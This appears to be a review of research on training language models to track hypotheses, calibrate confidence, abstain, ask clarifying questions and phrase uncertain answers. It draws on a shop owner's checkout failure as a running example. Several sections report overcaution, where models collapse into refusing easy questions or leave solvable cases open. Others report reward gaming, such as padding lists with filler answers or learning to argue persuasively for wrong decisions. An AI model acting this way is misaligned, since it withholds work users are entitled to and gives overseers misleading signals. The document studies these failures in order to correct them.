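Puri and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to give three answers per question on three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, the model gives plausible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms and history. In HotPotQA-Modified, each question has one right answer, but some or all of the necessary evidence is missing. In MBPP, the model writes short programs, and there are often several correct ways to write them.

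The table compares the simpler list reward with ordinary single-answer training. The researchers collected three separate responses from the single-answer model, then asked it for three answers in one response.

| Task | Training and request | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answer, three attempts | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Single answer, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
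| DDXPlus | List | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Single answer, three attempts | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Single answer, asked for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | List | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP | Single answer, three attempts | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| MBPP | Single answer, asked for a list | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| MBPP | List | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

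*Coverage* measures how many correct answers appear among the three. The paper describes it both as an average number and as a share, so it is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute figure. List training gave the best coverage on all three tasks and used at most about half as many tokens as three separate attempts. On the programming task, it also made the first answer much more accurate.

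On DDXPlus, coverage rose but first-answer accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. The new reward may not be the cause, because the single-answer model's accuracy fell just as far when the researchers merely asked it for a list. The pattern was similar when models also gave confidences. A model trained to give one answer and a confidence was right 55% of the time, but when it was asked for a list, its first answer was right only 32% of the time. Training to give lists raised that to 43%.

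Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens next. Having the right explanation on the list matters more if the assistant can ask another question or order a test, but the first answer matters more if the shop owner is about to undo the release and do nothing else. The reward ignores the order of the answers. In the version with confidences, the list would have earned 0.82 if tuberculosis had been correct instead of pneumonia, only 0.07 more. A developer could add a bonus for putting a correct answer first, or have the model write its list and then choose the leading hypothesis in a separate step.

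### Problems with the list reward

The model always gives three answers, whether the evidence leaves one plausible explanation or ten. Adding a filler answer with a confidence of 0 doesn't lower the reward, so training does little to discourage padding. When the researchers trained models to write two, three, four or five diagnoses, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 0.78 with two to 0.62 with five, although longer lists contained more correct diagnoses in total. A general assistant should be able to choose how many answers to give. One option would be to subtract a small penalty from the reward for each answer, so that the model includes an explanation only if it is probable enough to justify the penalty.

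The model also tended to make its confidences add up to 1, even when the right answer was probably missing from its list. On HotPotQA-Modified, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been well below 1, which the rules allowed. The model's first answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. List training didn't worsen calibration on DDXPlus, where the errors were 0.01 and 0.02.

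A catch-all hypothesis could solve this problem by letting the probabilities total 1 while leaving room for an answer the model hasn't named. With three weak guesses, the model might give them 0.10 each and the catch-all 0.70. The catch-all should count as correct for the Brier score when none of the named answers is right, but it should never earn the reward for correctness. Otherwise every list would contain a "correct" answer, and the model would have less incentive to find the real one. This suggestion is untested, but it works with the model's habit of making the total 1 instead of relying on training to remove that habit.

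A developer also needs to know what the probabilities refer to. In DDXPlus, an answer counts as correct if it appears on a reference list of plausible diagnoses, and the list for one patient in the paper has nine. A confidence of 0.9 in pneumonia means that pneumonia probably belongs on that list, not that the patient probably has it. These confidences can correctly add up to more than 1. To learn how likely each hypothesis is to be the actual cause, a model needs cases with a confirmed cause.

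Finally, the training is single-turn. The model receives all the available information at once, writes its list and gets its reward. It doesn't have to revise the list when new evidence arrives or ask for missing facts. It also gets no practice in deciding whether to answer, which needs a separate reward.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a model receives evidence in stages while acting as a booking assistant for five rounds. In each round it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which flight the user preferred. The user never describes their preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices.

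Because there are only 624 possible sets of preferences, a program can calculate the ideal answer. It starts by treating them all as equally probable, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the best expected value. Untrained models hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that such models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

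Qiu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of three models in two ways. Some copies imitated an assistant that was always given the user's choice in advance. Others imitated the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Taught with correct answers | Taught by the Bayesian program |
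|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian program itself went from 58% to 81%. Training on its educated guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, probably because a correct answer can depend on facts that the model doesn't have yet. Suppose the evidence so far favours the faulty release, but in one training case the database turns out to be at fault. Training the model to answer "database" at that point teaches it to go against the evidence. Such misleading answers would average out over enough cases, but the Bayesian program gives the reasonable conclusion every time.

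The models also did better on tasks they had not practised. Gemma trained on flights reached 66% accuracy on hotels after the last round, compared with 37% for the untrained model and 53% for the one taught with correct answers. In a simulated shop with real product descriptions, the corresponding figures were 73%, 54% and 61%. Training directly on shopping still worked better, but the flight training improved results without anyone having to write a Bayesian program for shopping, which would have been very hard.

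The researchers also recruited 500 people to choose flights. The Bayesian-taught models improved from round to round and did better than those taught with correct answers. They even beat the Bayesian program, which did worse with people whose choices didn't match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the start because most people have predictable tastes, but didn't learn from each person's choices.

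### Whether the model uses its beliefs

A model could imitate good recommendations without keeping track of the probabilities behind them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined this using the trained Gemma models. The Bayesian-taught model matched the ideal program's recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the model taught with correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no reliable difference to either model.

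The researchers then directly altered the models' beliefs about users' preferences. They averaged a model's internal signals for users with a strong preference, such as one for cheap flights, and inserted the average into other conversations. If the model relies on these beliefs, its recommendation should change only when the inserted preference favours a different flight. The Bayesian-taught model met this test 77% of the time. The other model met it 52% of the time, close to chance, so it made little use of its beliefs.

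In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues read each model's beliefs from its internal signals and had a program calculate the best flight based on those beliefs. This raised agreement with the ideal program from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model and from 69% to 78% for the other model. The Bayesian-taught model therefore already used its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors probably came from the beliefs themselves.

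However, the models learned to recommend a flight, not to report how sure they were. Judging by the probabilities they assigned to the three options, they were more decisive than the ideal program. This is unsurprising, since their training examples showed only the program's best choice, not how close the alternatives were. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than those the models made directly, which is another reason to let a program do the arithmetic.

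A developer could train an assistant to keep a list of hypotheses by having it imitate the full set of probabilities a program calculates after each message, much as in the experiments with films and word puzzles. For the checkout assistant, the developer might simulate an online shop, introduce faults and have the program calculate the probability of each explanation as clues arrive.

This would require someone to specify the possible faults and how likely each clue is under each fault. *BayesBench* found that smaller models tend to adapt too little to new evidence, so exact targets could be especially useful for them. But targets based on a poor simulation would teach the wrong probabilities. It is also unclear how well the skill would carry over to real shops. Training on flights helped with shopping, but the word-puzzle training didn't help with an unfamiliar puzzle.

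## Training a model to wait until the evidence is sufficient

A model won't learn to wait unless waiting sometimes earns more reward than answering. Developers can arrange this by penalizing wrong answers, by training on conversations with missing information, or by training on whole investigations that sometimes end without a conclusion. All three methods have made models hold back more. It is harder to keep models from holding back when they have enough evidence to answer.

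### The payoff rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing, as does a training reward based only on correctness. A guess may earn a point, while "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns nothing. Only one of the ten popular tests they examined gave any credit for admitting ignorance. They later published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

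Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, with each question and to score the response like this:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t / (1 − t) |

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t).

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75 and 9 points if t is 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a loss of 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

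After the shop owner's second message, the faulty release has a probability of 0.42. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so blaming the release earns 0.42 − 0.58 × 3 = −1.32 on average, and the assistant should abstain. If t is 0.25, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and blaming the release earns 0.23 on average. The owner would want a high threshold if a wrong repair is expensive and a low one if it is easy to undo.

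This rule suits an exam better than a conversation because it treats abstention as final, whereas an assistant in a conversation can ask a question and answer later. Suppose t is 0.25 and the assistant first asks whether the trouble began after Tuesday's release. If the answer is yes, blaming the release earns 0.79 on average, and if it is no, blaming the payment provider earns 0.28. The chances of a yes and a no are 0.45 and 0.55, so asking first earns an average of 0.45 × 0.79 + 0.55 × 0.28, or 0.51, more than twice the 0.23 for answering immediately. A model trained on isolated questions would still answer immediately, because 0.23 is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining. In a conversation, the reward should therefore depend on the final answer, with a small penalty for each question the assistant asks.

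### Using the rule as a reward

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect by itself on leading models. Training with a fixed penalty did work, and the size of the penalty affected how cautious the model became, but each trained model suited only one level of risk.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a single model to work at every threshold t. The researchers drew t at random for each training question and put it in the prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t.

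In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to how GRPO scales rewards. For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of responses. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. Whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, each wrong response ends up with −1.73, because the division cancels the larger penalty. The size of the penalty can affect training only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

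He and colleagues removed the division. The huge penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. At the highest threshold, though, at least 90% of its answers should have been correct, so it still answered too often.

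### Collapse into refusal

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to refuse questions it could easily answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen when answering every training question would lose points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer in general, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Once the model almost never answers, it almost never earns a reward for a correct answer, so training does little to make it start answering again.

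The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't prevent this, because its effect on training weakens along with the reward's. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model still got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 1.000 to less than 0.01. When they removed the hard questions' influence on the reward in a control run, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

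They solve this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, much as in Damani and colleagues' method, but gives correctness more weight. A program withholds low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. With the small model, this method raised the share of questions whose answers passed the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy also rose. However, the researchers calculated confidence from the model's internal signals and didn't test whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

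A model that can choose to abstain doesn't always collapse. Che and colleagues designed their training mixture so that always answering would lose points, and their model had to decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. He and colleagues' model kept answering about half of the questions even at the highest threshold, perhaps because it also trained on low thresholds, where answering usually scores better than abstaining. A developer can watch for collapse by tracking how often the model answers easy questions, since collapse can't be detected from the average reward.

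### Practice with incomplete conversations

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained models on split tasks like those of Laban and colleagues, in which the user gives the problem in pieces. In solvable conversations, the user gives every piece, and the model earns 1 point for a correct final answer. In unsolvable ones, the user stops before giving all the pieces, and the model earns 1 point for abstaining in its last reply. A conversation cut off after three of its five pieces looks exactly like the first three turns of a complete one, so the model also learns to hold off answering in the middle of a solvable conversation.

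The researchers first trained the model on complete problems, each given in a single message, and recorded its average reward. They then split the problems into two pieces. Each time the model's recent average reached 80% of the recorded level, they added another piece, up to five. In the last stage, the number of pieces varied at random. A small Qwen model did worse without this gradual increase in difficulty, which is called a *curriculum*.

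The main result is that training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on split tasks from 62.6% to 75.1% of its score when it received all the pieces in one message. The share of unsolvable conversations in which it abstained from answering rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The model was trained only on maths and programming, but it also improved on database queries and software function calls. Training it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro made it abstain more often but hardly changed its relative score on split tasks.

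The balance between the two kinds of conversation matters a great deal. The table shows results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Share of training conversations that were unsolvable | Split-task score, as a percentage of the one-message score | Abstained when the task was unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
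| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Making one training conversation in ten unsolvable was enough to teach the model most of the skill. When half were unsolvable, the model abstained correctly far more often but became nearly useless on tasks it could have solved. Anyone choosing a version only by how well it abstained would therefore have chosen the worst one. Li and colleagues suggest that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problem.

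Models may also benefit from practice with single incomplete messages. *ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two necessary facts from maths problems. Another model classified each response, which earned a reward of 1 if it asked for clarification, discussed the problem, hedged or refused, and 0 if it attempted an answer. On complete problems, a correct answer earned 1 as usual.

The table shows accuracy on maths problems delivered in pieces.

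| Model | Untrained | Ordinary RLVR | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

Ordinary RLVR made the models more likely to attempt an answer when information was missing. They still improved on split problems, apparently because they had become better at maths. ICPO improved the results further without reducing accuracy on ordinary maths tests. The paper gives ICPO's average gain over ordinary RLVR as 75%, but that figure matches the gain over the untrained models. The gain over ordinary RLVR is 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

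The ICPO reward is a weak fit for a general assistant because it scores a vague reply or a flat refusal as highly as a question that would get the missing fact. The curriculum method has a similar problem because the model only has to say that it abstains. In both tests, the simulated user eventually supplies every piece of information, so a model can score well without asking for anything. Real users may leave things out, as when a shop owner never mentions the nightly backup because nobody asked.

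In *Found in Conversation*, Chen and colleagues trained models to ask for missing information, starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Early in a conversation, when the task was still unclear, the example assistant said only that it needed more information. Later it asked for a specific fact, and a judge model checked that the fact was missing and necessary. The wording varied so that the models wouldn't just memorise a phrase.

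This stage alone taught the models to wait but also made them wait too often. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths problems split across several messages rose from 44.7% to 55.6%, below the 71.5% it reached when it received each problem in one message. The second stage used two copies of the model. One saw all the pieces in one message, and the other saw the full conversation, including its own earlier replies. Training brought the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer into line with the first copy's, which raised accuracy to 71.7%. When the earlier replies came from a fixed set of examples instead of the model itself, accuracy reached only 60.0%, so models apparently need practice at answering after their own replies.

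Four of the five trained models also used 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation, because they replaced long guesses with short requests. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, became less accurate when it received all the pieces at once, but the larger ones mostly kept their ability. The simulated users were cooperative. In a small extra test where users gave false values and later corrected them, the one model tested did about as well as before.

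*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the case for the second stage. Fine-tuning on financial conversations quickly taught models when to ask. The main remaining problem was that they often failed to give the right answer after receiving the clarification. Developers should therefore measure the decision to ask separately from the accuracy of the answer that follows a good question.

### Learning when to close an investigation

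In a split maths problem, the evidence is insufficient until the last piece arrives and sufficient afterwards. Real evidence often points towards a cause without establishing it, and the missing fact may never turn up. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, trained a model on investigations of this kind. Their dataset, *Nautil*, has 731 cases:

| Source | Cases | Cause established | Cause not established |
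|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and chemical-safety boards | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| US aviation accident reports | 142 | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 130 | 7 | 123 |
| Production servers at an internet company | 319 | 259 | 60 |

The model starts with a question about the cause, a short brief, a few items of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the remaining items. Half of the cases have at least 115 items. At each turn, the model writes a note with its current hypotheses, a hypothesis ledger and the next check that could distinguish between the hypotheses. It can then request up to 12 more items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case with a conclusion that cites the evidence, or leave it open and name what is missing.

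For most cases, the right decision comes from the official report. The server failures had no such reports, so Bi and colleagues used the decisions of GPT-6 Sol, which also wrote the example investigations. But when GPT-6 Sol investigated the server test cases again under the same conditions as the trained model, it closed only 5 of the 39 it had previously closed. The researchers therefore excluded the server cases from their main results. Of the remaining 64 test cases, 23 should be closed and 41 left open.

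### The example investigations

GPT-6 Sol planned each example investigation with access to the official analysis and outcome. A program checked the plan and rejected it if, for example, it cited evidence the investigator had not requested. GPT-6 Sol then added exact citations and a ledger that marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened.

Finally, GPT-6 Sol scored each result from −5 to +5 on whether the evidence supported the claims and whether the decision to close was honest. The researchers kept examples that scored at least 4 and allowed one revision of the final answer for those that scored 3. Of the 1,345 cases, 518 passed all the checks. Later additions and repairs brought the total to 731.

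This selection removed many bad examples, but the same model wrote and audited the examples. It also knew the outcome when it planned each investigation, so the examples follow the official argument instead of showing a real search. They probably teach a model more about weighing evidence than about recovering from a mistake.

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 545 of these investigations. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point for correctly closing a case or leaving it open and −1 for the wrong decision. The model also lost points for faults that a program could detect, such as citing evidence it hadn't read. The reward didn't depend on which cause the model named.

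### Three tests of closure

A model could make the right decision for a bad reason, so the researchers used three tests.

*Closure accuracy* measures how often the model closes cases it should close and leaves open cases it should leave open. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of these two rates, so a model that closes every case scores 50%.

*Evidence dependence* measures whether a decision changes when the evidence behind it is removed. The researchers removed the evidence GPT-6 Sol had cited for its conclusion from one version of a case, and an equal number of other items from a control version. If a model closes the control version but leaves the first open, its decision depends on the relevant evidence and not just on the amount of evidence.

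*Conclusion and gap quality* comes from a checklist that GPT-6 Sol completed for each final answer. The checklist covers whether the answer gives the right cause, whether it addresses alternatives, and whether it *overstates* the evidence by presenting as established what the evidence only suggests. If the model left the case open, the checklist also covers whether it named the right missing evidence.

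In one test case, a small aircraft failed to climb on two take-offs, and on the third it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A later test found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. The untrained model declared an engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, even though it wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined. The model trained on the examples left the case open, citing the unsupervised test and the unavailable records.

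### What the training changed

| Result | Untrained 9B model | Gemini 3.8 Flash | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases it should close | 81% | 100% | 45% | 81% |
| Left open cases it should leave open | 19% | 59% | 94% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 49.9 | 79.3 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Closure rate, unrelated evidence removed | 93% | 100% | 52% | 77% |
| Closure rate, grounds removed | 87% | 93% | 26% | 61% |
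| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 91% | 35% | 38% |
| Named the right cause | 54% | 84% | 56% | 62% |
| Right cause without overstatement | 3% | 9% | 43% | 36% |

Imitation greatly reduced overstatement, but the model then closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. Reinforcement learning corrected most of this excess caution and raised balanced accuracy from 69.2 to 83.3.

The evidence-removal test gives the clearest sign that imitation taught the model more than caution. Removing the evidence for a conclusion reduced the imitation-trained model's closure rate by 26 points compared with the control. The rate fell by 6 points for the untrained model and 7 for Gemini, and both still usually closed the case.

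Training hardly improved the model's ability to find causes, and Gemini was much better at it. But Gemini presented its conclusions as more certain than the evidence allowed, and it closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is good at diagnosis will also leave a case open when the evidence is insufficient.

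The overstatement figures depend on which judge is used. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the rate was 81% for the untrained model's answers, 55% for Gemini's and 11% for the imitation-trained model's. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but with every judge Bi and colleagues tried, the rate was far lower after training.

The trained models were also poor at identifying missing evidence. When the imitation-trained model left a case open, it named something specific that was missing only 32% of the time, whereas Gemini always did. An assistant that tells a shop owner the cause is unproven is of little use if it doesn't say what evidence would settle the question.

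### Which parts of the training mattered

Bi and colleagues repeated the training with parts removed or with a different reward. The evidence-removal column shows the percentage-point change in closure rate compared with the control.

| Training | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Balanced accuracy | Evidence removal | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all examples | 45% | 94% | 69.2 | −26 | 35% |
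| Imitation, no ledger | 62% | 90% | 76.3 | −9 | 39% |
| Imitation, no unclosed cases | 94% | 0% | 47.1 | −9 | 84% |
| Reward for decision, plus judged quality on every attempt | 17% | 96% | 56.7 | −16 | 19% |
| Reward for decision, plus judged quality if the decision was right | 57% | 89% | 73.0 | −20 | 33% |
| Reward for decision only | 81% | 85% | 83.3 | −16 | 38% |

When the model was trained on hundreds of careful, well-cited investigations that all ended in a conclusion, it never left a case open. A developer who trains an assistant only on solved support tickets would probably get the same result.

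Balanced accuracy rose slightly without the ledger, though the rise could be due to chance. But the effect of removing the grounds shrank from 26 points to 9. So keeping a ledger seems to make the model's decision depend more on the evidence, even if it doesn't make the decision right more often. The difference is uncertain on the 23 main cases alone but clear when the server cases are included. Asking the untrained model to keep a ledger barely helped, since it still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers.

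When the researchers added the judge's checklist score to the reward on every attempt, to reward good explanations as well as correct decisions, the model was closing almost no cases by the tenth training step. They suspect the cause is how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a case wrongly leave it open. They all get the same reward for the decision, so the model learns nothing from it. But the judge still scores some of these wrong answers higher than others, and training makes the model write more answers like those. The model can thus learn to argue more convincingly for leaving a case open when it should have closed it.

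Counting the checklist score only when the decision was right avoided the collapse, but it raised balanced accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 14.1 points when only the decision was rewarded.

But the simpler reward made the model less attentive to alternatives. The share of final answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%, and removing the grounds for a conclusion had less effect than before. The reward covered neither behavior, so it didn't reinforce them. A developer who wants an assistant to keep several hypotheses open shouldn't choose between versions by closure accuracy alone. The version that imitated the examples closed too few cases, but its decisions followed the evidence more closely.

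### A shortcut that reads no evidence

A rule that ignores the evidence can nearly match the best model's closure accuracy. Board cases usually establish a cause, while aviation and vehicle investigations usually don't, so a program that closes every board case and leaves the others open scores 83.0 on the 64 test cases. The model scores 83.3 after reinforcement learning.

The researchers therefore also calculated balanced accuracy separately within each source and averaged the results. The source-only rule scores exactly 50 on this measure, the imitation-trained model 60.4 and the model after reinforcement learning 74.1, so the model must be using more than the source. But only three aviation cases and two vehicle cases in the test should be closed, so a few different answers could change the average noticeably. The researchers also used 22 of the 64 test cases to choose which version of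 the reinforcement-learning model to keep.

The evidence-removal test avoids the shortcut, because both versions of a case have the same source. But it has only 23 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point drop is wide, from about 9 to 44 points. And the removed evidence was what GPT-6 Sol had cited, so another model could sometimes have had good reasons to close the case using what remained.

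It is also unclear whether the skill carries over to new fields. Bi and colleagues tested the models on 141 cases from unfamiliar areas, including pipeline accidents, medicine and industrial processes. Overall accuracy rose with training, but no model was clearly better than chance within individual fields. The set included 18 faults in online software systems, all of which should have been closed. The untrained model closed 94% of them, the imitation-trained model closed none, and the model after reinforcement learning closed 7%. An assistant trained this way might leave the shop owner's checkout problem unresolved no matter how good the evidence became.

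Better training data might help. In CaRT, matched examples that differed only in the last answer stopped a model from relying on the length of the conversation. A developer could similarly pair each case that should be closed with a copy that lacks the deciding evidence. Both cases in a pair would have the same source, so the model could only use the evidence to tell which one to close. The source would still be a strong clue overall, because most aviation and vehicle cases would remain open. Bi and colleagues began a training run that included such copies but stopped it early and did not evaluate it fully.

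## Giving a usable answer instead of a hedge

An assistant can keep a good list of hypotheses and still write a useless reply. In a usable reply, it normally names one explanation, gives its probability and tells the user what to do or check. Experiments with readers support being this specific. They also suggest that expressing doubt about an answer helps people only when the answer is wrong.

### Three ways to hedge

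An *unranked list* names several explanations without saying which is most likely, even though the assistant has already weighed them.

A *vague qualifier* is a word such as "possibly" or "may" used without any detail about the doubt. *U-Lens* (2026) lists several other ways to express doubt in words, including statements of confidence, explanations of the uncertainty and cues about which part may be unreliable. All of these are more informative to the user than "possibly".

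A *needless question* is one whose answer wouldn't change the reply. Asking one may make the user less careful, even though it looks careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, along with prepared replies from an AI assistant. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the limit was one.

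People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% of replies when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

These questions served a purpose, because the replies were based on people's answers, and people also accepted more of the correct replies. The experiment didn't test needless questions, which might give the same false reassurance without improving the reply.

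### What to put in the reply

The assistant should state the leading explanation first, with its probability given as a number or as a word with a defined probability range. It should mention an alternative only if it would change what the user does or checks. It should also name the observation that would change the answer.

The table applies this to the checkout example. The probability that Tuesday's release caused the trouble is 0.42 after the owner's second message, and rises to 0.84 if the owner then confirms that the trouble began after the release.

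| Reply | Release at 0.42 | Release at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcommitted | "The latest release broke your checkout. Undo it and the problem will go away." | "The latest release broke your checkout. Undo it and the problem will go away." |
| Hedged | "This could be the release, the payment provider, the database or something else. It may be worth looking into all of them." | "This could be the release, the payment provider, the database or something else. It may be worth looking into all of them." |
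| Usable | "The leading suspect is the latest app release, at about 40%. The payment provider is next, at about 30%. Do customers on the previous version of the app see the same failures? If so, the release is probably not the cause, and you should call the provider. Until you know, send app customers to the website." | "Tuesday's release is highly likely to be the cause (about 85%). Undo it now. If the checkout still fails afterwards, the cause is something else, so send me the error messages from the failed orders." |

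Neither the overcommitted reply nor the hedged one changes between the columns, so the owner can't tell from either that the evidence has become much stronger. At 0.84, the overcommitted reply recommends the right action but doesn't prepare the owner for the roughly one case in six in which the failures continue.

Only the first usable reply mentions the payment provider. At 0.42, the owner may soon need to call the provider, and under the stopping rule it is still better to ask another question. At 0.84, the owner should undo the release whichever explanation is second most likely. If nobody has checked for an intruder's code on the payment page, the reply should also mention that unlikely but dangerous possibility.

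### Words and numbers

After the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, nearly all the intelligence organisations that set a policy on expressing probability chose a fixed vocabulary, in which a term such as "highly likely" stands for a range such as 80–90%. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reviewed the research and concluded that plain numbers are better on balance. Numbers are harder to get from analysts, and readers who are bad with numbers may misunderstand them, but training and practice can reduce both problems. The paper treats the drawbacks of words as inherent.

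*Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that people often ignore keys that give the numerical meaning of probability words, so publishing one may not help much. Putting the number next to the word is safer, as in the reply at 0.84.

Stating the number matters even more at 0.42, because the release can be the most likely cause and still probably not be the cause. An owner who hears only "most likely" could easily miss this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a ten-step scale with models, on which 0.42 is "less than even" and 0.84 is "highly likely". Round numbers are enough, since the likelihoods behind them are guesses.

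The assistant should give a probability as a number and separately say what to do, because the number doesn't replace advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

An assistant that gives a probability should also say what the number refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI chatbot users about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. "A 40% chance that the release is the cause" avoids these misunderstandings better than "40% confidence".

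### How users respond to expressions of doubt

Confidence ratings seem to affect people only slightly. Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one answer about gardening, maths or medicine. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. When people learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if it had been marked as high confidence and 0.41 if low. However, participants only rated a screenshot and had no decision to make.

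In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether doubt helps people catch mistakes. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see the AI's board. Participants read the exchange and decided whether to accept the AI's move. The table shows four of the five versions, each judged by 41 or 42 people.

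| The AI's message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and doubt whenever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description expressed no doubt but still helped a good deal, because people could compare it with the instruction. An assistant can help the shop owner in the same way by stating the fact its answer depends on, as in "I suspect the release because only the mobile app fails". The owner can then correct it if it is wrong.

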